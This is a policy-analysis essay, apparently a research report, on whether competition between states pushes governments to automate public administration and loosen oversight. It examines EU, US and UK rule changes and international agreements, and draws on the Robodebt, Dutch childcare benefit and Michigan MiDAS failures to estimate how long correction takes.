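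In the present wave, it is easy to see governments learning from each other. Ilves, the Estonian specialist, co-founded an initiative called The Agentic State and spoke at the UAE's retreat about the most successful models around the world. Rivals in a serious race would be unlikely to share their methods so freely, but a country can share its methods and still want to stay ahead, particularly if it hopes to sell them.

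### Money, staff and suppliers

Governments almost everywhere include cost among their official reasons for adopting AI, and they would have this reason even without foreign rivals. In the United States, the government partly caused the staff shortage that Will reported at the Agriculture Department. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* points out that the federal government is cutting its expert workforce just as it adopts AI.

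The cuts also affect oversight. Brookings reports that the federal government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise since the start of 2025. An agency with few AI experts has to rely on its suppliers to tell it whether a system works.

Contractors helped develop 63% of the American government AI uses for which agencies report the developer, and 72% of those in full operation. More than three quarters of the largest American agencies have each given a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot to at least 10,000 employees. The UAE's partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. These figures and partnerships don't prove that companies are driving adoption, because a government that had decided to automate for any other reason would also need to buy software. But vendors have a strong incentive to tell ministers what neighbouring countries have bought,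 so they may spread the idea that governments are in a race.

Brookings lists several obstacles to government adoption of AI: cautious managers, slow purchasing, inflexible budgets, low public trust and a shortage of skilled staff. American agencies begin planning a budget a year and a half before the year it covers, and AI can change a lot in that time. Three administrations have wanted faster adoption, but these obstacles remain. If foreign competition were putting strong pressure on civilian offices, the government would probably have removed more of them by now.

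### When citizens use AI first

An agency may also turn to AI because the public already uses it. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI makes applications so easy to write that a rise in their number or complexity seriously strains an agency. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their cases in 2025. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-written ones.

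Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for services where AI may have raised demand. They started with 2,288 services and kept only those with a plausible way for AI to raise demand, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who linked the change to AI. That left 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials made the link in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

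These numbers don't measure how much AI has contributed. Demand for benefits or court hearings also rises when the economy weakens or a law changes, and an official with a backlog may find it convenient to blame AI. Only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In almost all the cases, people used a chatbot to write text and then submitted it themselves. Agents that navigate government websites on their own hardly appear yet, and many services aren't ready for them. Parazzoli and Monge cite a World Bank-led comparison of 166 countries. In every country, AI systems could describe public services better than agents could use them.

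An agency overwhelmed by applications can discourage them with fees, limits or a requirement to appear in person, or it can add capacity by hiring people or deploying AI. Schmitz and colleagues expect that one or the other will usually be enough. But discouraging applications is much faster than adding capacity, and it does the most harm to people who can't pay or travel.

This is at least as worrying for democratic control as foreign competition is. Of the 84 cases, 19 involve courts and legal services, 10 involve complaints to regulators, and others involve public consultations and requests for information, all channels that overseers depend on. If a government charges for information requests to stop a flood of them, a journalist investigating its benefits software has to pay too. If it uses AI to answer the requests instead, the agency's own software helps determine what the journalist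 sees.

Digital identity could ease this choice. An agency that knows whom each agent acts for can limit one person's thousand requests without charging everyone else. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity to the most exposed services. Estonia's modest plan therefore looks more useful than the headlines about it suggested.

### What the officials in charge think

Senior digital officials from several countries see AI's capabilities outpacing its governance. In September 2026 they explained why they had set up a working group on agentic AI at the OECD. Their views were their own and not necessarily the OECD's.

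Their opinion carries some weight because their job is to get governments to use technology, and they might have been expected to play down the problem. But officials who design safeguards benefit when governments think safeguards are urgent. The group also described the gap as a challenge their countries share, and chose to work on it together "rather than separately". Governments locked in a race would not usually do this, although the officials who attend such meetings are not the ministers who set the deadlines.

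### How to tell pressure from an excuse

A government under real competitive pressure should behave differently from one that only talks about a race.

| Evidence | If rivals are forcing the pace | If the race is mainly a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The programme speeds up after a particular competitor automates, and slows if that competitor stops | The programme follows a budget cut, a new minister or a supplier's offer |
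| Choice of offices | Offices that affect investment, trade or defence go first | The offices that are cheapest or easiest to automate go first |
| Internal papers | Officials estimate what the country would lose by waiting | Rivals appear in speeches but not in the case for spending the money |
| Reviews | Ministers shorten reviews where delay would help a competitor | Ministers shorten reviews everywhere, including for dog licences |

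Judging by the public record, the civilian programmes fit the right-hand column better, though not perfectly. The UAE's first agents include one for tax audits, which companies might care about, but also one for technical support. American uses are concentrated in health, science, law enforcement and office work. The best evidence would be internal papers, which governments often keep secret for decades.

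Even good papers could mislead a researcher. A minister may sincerely fear a rival and also welcome the excuse to cut staff. If a government acts on what it expects a rival to do, the researcher will find no earlier foreign decision that prompted it. And after years of competition, officials may have come to care about things like rankings for their own sake, as Dafoe's theory would suggest.

Comparing agencies within one country could avoid some of these problems. Company registries face foreign competition because companies can choose where to register, while benefits offices face almost none because people who claim disability benefits usually can't take their claims to another country. If a registry and a benefits office have similar budgets, similar staff shortages and access to the same software, but the registry automates first and cuts its reviews more, competition is a likely cause.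 If the benefits office moves just as fast, foreign competition probably doesn't explain its pace, even if a minister says it does.

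## Whether oversight rules have been loosened to compete

Governments also write the rules for their own use of AI. Changes to those rules are easier to trace than a minister's motives, because lawmakers have to publish the new text and usually give a reason for it. If rivalry is weakening oversight, some governments will have cut the checks on their own offices to keep up with other countries.

### Europe's sixteen-month delay

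The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on uses it lists as high-risk, many of which are in government. The list includes software that helps decide who gets a public benefit or has to repay one, as well as many systems for policing, asylum, border control, courts and school admissions. It doesn't include ordinary tax assessment, so the tax agency in the invented case could probably use AI to refuse companies' research credits without taking on these duties.

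For a listed use, the supplier must test and document the system, make it keep logs, and design it so that a person can override it. A public body must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it, and register that use in an EU database. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date and moved the start to 2 December 2027.

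The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had asked for more than a delay, but the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected some of what it asked for.

| Rule | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal of November 2025 | Final law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for listed uses | August 2026 | When technical standards are ready, and by December 2027 at the latest | December 2027 |
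| Registering a system on the list that its supplier considers low-risk | Required | Abolished | Required, with a shorter entry |
| Making sure staff understand AI | Suppliers and users must ensure it | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Suppliers and users must support it, but to no set level |

The registration rule matters a lot for public offices. A supplier can declare that a listed system isn't high-risk because it only does preparatory work, such as sorting benefit claims before an official decides them. Outsiders have a chance of noticing a wrong declaration only if the system appears in a register.

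The main reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that preparations were late. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell suppliers how to comply, and some countries had not yet set up their supervising authorities. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* also describes the aim as waiting for the standards. Two committees of the European Parliament backed the deal by 93 votes to 4. The final law's opening explanations use the word "competitiveness" only once, to justify helping companies that must meet two sets of product rules, which is unrelated to benefits offices.

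The European Commission relied much more on competitiveness when it proposed the Omnibus. Its memorandum begins with the EU's competitiveness and regulatory burdens, and mentions making the EU "a global leader in AI". But the Omnibus was one of ten packages to simplify EU law, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, and others dealt with farming, chemicals and cars. The Commission was therefore also easing rules in many areas unrelated to the race to build AI.

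Both reasons are probably genuine. A supplier can't easily prove that it meets a standard that doesn't exist yet. But missing standards don't explain the whole delay. A benefits office can register its software and assess how a wrong refusal would affect a claimant without them, so lawmakers could have let those duties start on time.

The Commission was worried mostly about competition between companies. The AI Act puts companies and public bodies under the same timetable, so a delay meant to help European businesses also postponed checks on the police and benefits offices. Competition could therefore weaken oversight of government even if no minister wanted to automate faster than a rival country.

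Nobody has measured how the delay affected scrutiny, and doing so would be hard because the duties had never applied. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, and it expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights. That expectation is hard to accept in the case of a claimant whom an unassessed system wrongly refuses in early 2027, although data protection law still gives that person some rights against fully automated decisions.

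A grace period could have effects that outlast the delay. If a supplier lawfully puts one unit of a system into service before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. Moving the cut-off later lets more systems qualify. The 2024 Act set an August 2030 limit on this exemption for systems meant for public authorities. An agent may lose the exemption sooner if its supplier keeps replacing the underlying model, because a significant design change makes the full duties apply.

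The same law also tightened some rules. It banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It gave the EU's AI Office powers to inspect and fine suppliers, mainly those that build both an AI model and the system that runs on it. Its effect on equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights is mixed. They now have to request an agency's AI documents through a market regulator, but the regulator must obtain them without undue delay, and the bodies keep any other powers to request documents directly.

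### What American agencies no longer have to do

In March 2024 the Biden administration's budget office, OMB, issued a memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. The new memo merges the rights and safety categories into "high-impact" AI, the label agencies now use in their inventories.

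Most of the Biden-era checks remain in the Trump administration's rules. Agencies must still test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects in writing, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer appeals to a human, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). They must also pause or stop using a system that doesn't comply, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. An expert quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* saw "more overlap than I expected" but said important things were left out. Even the phrase "principal basis", which lets agencies decide that a system isn't high-impact, comes from the Biden rules.

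The cuts were to extra practices for AI that affected people's rights. Under the 2024 memo, agencies had to check such systems for discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and let them choose a human instead where practicable. Losing the notice requirement may damage oversight most, because a veteran can still appeal a refusal but may not know that software was involved, and so has less reason to question how it works.

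Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that agencies can still waive requirements through the same process as under the 2024 rules. They can do so if a requirement would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Falling behind another country isn't one of the grounds, though an official could try to stretch "critical operations" to cover it. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

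The 2025 memo also gave agencies 365 days to document their compliance. The earlier deadline was December 2024, so agencies effectively got sixteen more months, about the same extension as European agencies got. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies now have to build more of their own safeguards, and that small agencies may struggle, including some whose systems mostly affect poor people.

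The new memo carries out a presidential order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which refers to keeping America dominant in AI but doesn't name China. Rivalry with China can't easily explain the difference between the two memos, because China was also a rival in 2024 and the Biden administration also wanted agencies to adopt AI to stay competitive. The new president was ending diversity and equity programmes across the government, and dropping discrimination checks fits that campaign much better than it fits a race with China. The new memo kept the requirement to test systems before use, which can delay them for months. An administration that mainly wanted speed would have been more likely to cut that testing.

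The gaps in the latest inventory show poor compliance with oversight rules, but no comparable figure exists for the 2024 rules, so nobody can tell whether the new memo made compliance worse.

### Britain's slow register

Since February 2024, British departments have had to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or deals directly with the public. The record describes the tool's part in decisions, who oversees it and its risks. By late November 2025, departments had published only "over 36" records, according to the technology minister Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*. By the spring of 2026 there were 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, and departments had met a target to publish a record for every tool identified by March 2025. Either they published many records in a few months, or the minister's figure was already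 out of date.

The target left out the public bodies attached to departments, any tool identified after March 2025, and any tool that a department had overlooked. The duty also comes from government policy rather than statute. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called for better compliance, according to Glitch's *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*. In May 2026 the technology department told the committee that it had postponed most of its deadlines for acting on the committee's report on government AI until the autumn or later. The main reasons it gave, in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), were a shortage of resources and the work of coordinating across government, not foreign competition.

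The number of records doesn't show how much scrutiny they lead to. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes the responsible team's plan to check whether the records achieve their purpose. A useful measure would be how often a record helped a journalist, a court or a member of parliament find a fault. Australia has a similar policy and similar problems. ADM+S's *AI Transparency in Practice* found that agencies' AI statements were often hard to locate and that some broke the rules.

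Britain loosened its limits on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows organisations, including public bodies, to leave a wider range of significant decisions entirely to software, provided that people can contest the decision and have a human intervene. Ministers promoted the Act as a way to raise economic growth and save officials' time.

A threat can also push a government to tighten its rules. After a 2026 cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that seems to have involved AI tools, the government promised to review whether a new cybersecurity bill should cover its own services. The bill currently covers health, energy, water and data centres.

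### Agreements to take the pressure off

In the two-state game, an agreement could stop both states from skipping a review. It would have to cover the right offices, bind the governments that signed it, and let each see what the others were doing.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Governments that join must keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, including courts and the separation of powers. They must also document systems that could significantly affect people's rights, so that those people can challenge decisions.

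The treaty binds only states that ratify it, not those that have only signed. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt national security work, the areas where rivalry is strongest. Members must report to each other on what they have done, but no international inspector can visit a benefits office to check. China took no part in the negotiations.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 2026, applies to the most advanced AI models and the companies that develop them. It commits its signatories to common methods of evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and shared warnings about serious incidents. It does not cover benefits, taxes or appeals. Agencies could gain indirectly, since they buy these models and the signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations. Governments also promise safe channels for whistleblowers, which might protect an official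 who reports a dangerous system.

The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments. The copy in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine, including Britain and Japan, and adds "verification" to the areas that need immediate results. The declaration doesn't create a body to do this verification. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The United States and China had not signed.

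Britain hopes to bring the United States and China into a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check developers, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. The first could apply to a tax office, but the others are mostly about developers and misuse. The compact is still a proposal. American reservations and Chinese ambitions will make it hard to agree, according to a Politico report relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). G20 agreements don't usually bind anyone in law, and the United Arab Emirates, which plans to automate faster than almost any other government, isn't a member.

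Rival states might find it easier to check an agreement about automated administration than one about AI models. Governments could publish how long they tested each system, how often it made mistakes and how many appeals succeeded. A rival's journalists and auditors could read these figures without inspecting anything secret. Estonia has already translated and tried out Britain's recording standard, so governments can copy each other's safeguards as well as software. The published figures might be false, and rivals would find this hardest to detect in countries without a free press or independent courts.

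Many of these rules don't need an international agreement. Benefits offices face almost no foreign competition, so a parliament can require its own to provide notices, appeals and registers without losing anything to a rival state. Britain has nevertheless prioritised an international deal over a dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That priority makes some sense for regulating AI developers, which can move abroad, but much less for regulating a government's own offices.

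### What a legal text can show about motive

Researchers can learn more from comparing drafts of these texts than from reading the published reasons for them. The Commission tried to abolish a registration duty and lawmakers restored it, so support for lighter rules had limits. Because the EU passed the Omnibus under its power to regulate the single market, lawmakers had reason to write about compliance costs and uniform rules even if some of them were thinking about China. The hundreds of people who voted for the text may also have had different motives.

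If the standards are ready in 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, its stated reason, that the standards were late, will not explain the new delay. If the duties start on time, the case that competitiveness was the real motive will look weaker.

Comparing legal texts is least useful when a government weakens oversight without changing a rule. For example, a minister may drop a planned law for fear of falling behind a rival state, or an agency may ignore a duty that is still in force.

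## When automated administration failed, and how long correction took

For more than four years, between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency ignored its legal duty to assess people's income fortnight by fortnight. Its debt-collection software used a yearly average instead. Official inquiries, courts and auditors have documented this scheme, known as Robodebt, well enough to date the oversight gap. They have done the same for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and, in less detail, for Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. All three cases involved much simpler software than today's agents.

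### Debts made from an average

Suppose a woman is unemployed for half the year, truthfully reports that she earned nothing, and then earns A$26,000 from a new job in the other half. Robodebt's software would take her yearly income from the tax office and divide it equally among 26 fortnights, counting A$1,000 of income in each fortnight when she had reported none. The agency would then ask her to explain the difference, sometimes several years later. If she couldn't, it would say she owed money.

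The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, and collected about A$751 million of it. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the victims' latest compensation.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging, and said the new approach "will not change how income is assessed". By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn widespread public criticism, and in January 2017 the agency paused it. The agency resumed the scheme after the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found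 that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

People who appealed to a tribunal often won. The tribunal rejected income averaging in at least 424 cases, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, and in March 2017 a tribunal member explained why the scheme was unlawful. The government did not appeal, and it kept the scheme running. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out that an appeal would have made the rulings public. Because the rulings stayed private, people who won avoided their own debts, but the software kept treating everyone else the same way.

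Legal challenges ended the averaging. Two recipients sued with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and in September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the practice were unlawful. The government abandoned it in November and later promised refunds. It also agreed to a settlement of A$112 million, which a court approved in 2021.

A Senate committee published five interim reports, then called for a Royal Commission in its final report, *Accountability and justice*. The government elected in May 2022 set one up. The Commission exposed documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen in 2021, and these led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The last payments are due in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Ministers had expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion,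 according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

### A year's benefit for a missing signature

Dutch parents have received childcare benefit since 2005. Before the law passed, the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a clause for cases of extreme hardship. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the cabinet refused, effectively arguing that the tax authority should "operate like a machine".

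From 2009 the authority applied an "all or nothing" rule. A parent who received, for example, €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of her own share of the fees had to return the full €10,000, even though it had already gone to the nursery. A missing signature could have the same result. The government's lawyer had advised the authority to judge each case on its merits.

A model trained on past applications flagged suspicious new ones for staff to examine, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority later found this discriminatory. Staff also stopped payments to every parent at a suspected nursery before investigating any of them individually. They labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people malicious or grossly negligent, which barred them from affordable repayment plans. A later sample check found that 94% of these labels were unjustified by the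 standards of 2020.

Human officials therefore did much of the harm. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes someone at a later hearing as saying, "They were not automated decisions". The scandal is weaker evidence about software than its reputation suggests, but it is better evidence of how long an agency can apply a harsh rule to thousands of people before anyone stops it.

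The national Ombudsman had criticised the government's fraud policy since 2010. In 2017 he reported on several hundred families at one childcare organisation, but the responsible minister treated them as an isolated case. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and reversed itself only in October 2019. By then journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had pursued the story for months. Parliament made the government suspend compulsory repayments in November, and a new rule took effect in December.

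The authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), though the debts may not have caused every removal.

Redress has been slow and inaccurate. Officials had assessed all 69,000-plus applications by the end of 2025, and recognised victims received €40,400 on average, according to a letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. Claims for further damage continue, and Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the responsible minister had to intervene again in September 2026 to prevent delays.

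According to an investigation by the newspaper NRC, summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), at least 20,000 parents received compensation although they weren't really victims. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, and real victims got help later as a result (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026)). The number of people compensated is therefore a poor measure of how many were harmed.

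### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's system, MiDAS, came closest to deciding cases alone. It compared claims for unemployment benefits with employers' records. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

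MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. A state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The error rate for all the cases was probably lower. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed from a further batch of about 28,000, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

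The worst period of false fraud accusations by Michigan's automated unemployment claims system ended in August 2015, after local journalists had begun to report on them. That autumn the state's unemployment agency said that staff would start to double-check the system's findings. One of the state auditor's 2016 reports found that the agency had not properly notified accused people in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. In December 2023 it was still planning to replace the technology.

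### Where the time went

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 433,000 | Tens of thousands of parents | At least 20,000 wrongly accused |
| Start | July 2015 | 2009 (all-or-nothing rule) | October 2013 |
| Early warning | Late 2014, from government lawyers | 2009, from the government's lawyer | By 2015, from local journalists |
| Halt | November 2019 | October to December 2019 | August 2015 |
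| Time from start to halt | 52 months | About 10 years | 22 months |
| Redress | Until 2028 | Unfinished in late 2026 | Case reviews to 2017, settlement in 2022 |

Only Michigan stopped the main harm within an ordinary electoral term, and none of the three governments finished compensating people in that time. This supports the recovery claim fairly strongly, although all three eventually backed down.

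An oversight gap is the time overseers need to find a problem plus the time it takes to make the government act. Public criticism of Robodebt was widespread about 17 months after the scheme began, but the government took another 35 months, about twice as long, to end it. The Royal Commission thought that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by the start of 2017. The scheme affected about 8,300 people a month on average, so stopping it then would have spared about 280,000 people if cases had been spread evenly over time, which they weren't.

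The Global Observatory's *Political Machines* argues that automated government is "too fast and too ubiquitous" for people to keep up with, and proposes AI agents that would represent citizens. Such agents might find faults sooner, but they would have helped less where officials already knew of the fault and hid it, or where judges approved the rule.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed remedies for both parts of the gap. A new or existing body would audit automated decisions, and agencies would publish their algorithms for experts to examine. The tribunal would publish important first-level rulings, and officials would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. Services Australia, the agency that now runs welfare payments, says the government has accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

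### Why better software can need faster oversight

Automation can also increase the harm done before a problem is corrected, even if correction takes no longer. Suppose an office makes 20,000 decisions a month and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 1,000 errors a month. If overseers take 30 months to correct the problem, the errors will have harmed 30,000 people. After the office automates, it makes 200,000 decisions a month and gets only 2.5% wrong, but that is 5,000 errors a month, which harm 30,000 people in six months.

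| | Decisions a month | Error rate | Time to correction | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20,000 | 5% | 30 months | 30,000 |
| Automated, faster correction | 200,000 | 2.5% | 6 months | 30,000 |
| Automated, same delay | 200,000 | 2.5% | 30 months | 150,000 |
| Automated, same number of decisions | 20,000 | 2.5% | 30 months | 15,000 |

Although each decision is half as likely to be wrong as before, overseers have to correct errors five times as fast to keep the total harm the same. If correction still took 30 months, the error rate would have to fall to 0.5%.

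The last row shows a serious limit on this argument. An office that handles a fixed number of applications does less harm when its error rate falls, even if its overseers are no faster. The danger is greatest where cheap software lets an agency do much more of something it used to do rarely, such as searching old records for overpayments. Before Robodebt, Australian officials looked into about 20,000 income discrepancies a year, and by late 2016 the software was raising about that many a week.

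More errors may also attract attention sooner. If a scandal takes 30,000 victims, the automated office will have one in six months. Robodebt fits this quite well, since criticism grew soon after the scheme expanded. But the larger number of victims didn't make the government respond any faster.

### Newer AI

No failure of newer AI in government has yet had an inquiry as thorough as these. Medicare's AI scheme for approving treatments, which began in January 2026, is contested and may get one. The companies that run it earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse treatment, although a clinician has to confirm each refusal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for records, which began to come out only eight months after the scheme started. They don't show how many decisions were wrong or whether the AI caused the errors.

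New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023, and by March 2024 journalists had found it advising businesses to break the law. It stayed online, and in January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would get rid of it. The fault came to light within about five months, but the city took another 22 to decide to act, even though the chatbot only gave advice and the city could have switched it off quickly.

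### No rival state was involved

None of the three older failures involved a foreign competitor. In Australia the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, wanted budget savings and promised to be a "welfare cop". The Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered the money every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits, which gave it a reason to find fraud whether or not any existed. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a later inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, also blames budget cuts and says that members of parliament and journalists helped drive the tough policy on fraud. Michigan was looking for fraud in its own unemployment programme.

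Governments can lose control of an automated office for purely domestic reasons, which is the main complication for the idea that interstate competition endangers democratic control. In the two-state game, competition with a rival gave governments an incentive to skip review, but a savings target can create the same incentive. An agreement between states would not have removed any of these targets.

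Rivalry could still make such failures worse. Robodebt's ministers could pause it in January 2017 without fearing that another country would gain from the delay. If they had believed a rival was pulling ahead, they might have refused even that pause, and officials would have had another reason to keep the lawyers' doubts out of the Cabinet papers. This is speculation, and none of the three cases can test it. They do show that courts, journalists and legislators can defeat a government that has money at stake, but it would probably be harder to defeat one that could also claim that national security was at risk.

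### Failures that never became scandals

Public inquiries cover only some failures and rarely cover systems that work. Suppose ten agencies install faulty software. Staff at four of them notice within a month and fix it. At three others, the faults last for years and lead to public inquiries. Nobody ever finds the faults at the remaining three. A researcher who reads only the inquiries will conclude that correction takes years, even though four agencies corrected their faults much sooner and three never did. The researcher also won't know how many other agencies installed software that worked.

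The errors themselves are just as hard to count. People who receive a demand for money they don't owe have a reason to complain. People who are overpaid usually have no reason to, and people who never learn that they were entitled to a benefit can't. The state auditor found that only 8% of MiDAS fraud accusations survived appeal, but this is weak evidence about people who never appealed, some of whom may have been guilty and others too frightened or confused to respond. An auditor can find these hidden errors only by checking a random sample of all decisions, including unchallenged ones.
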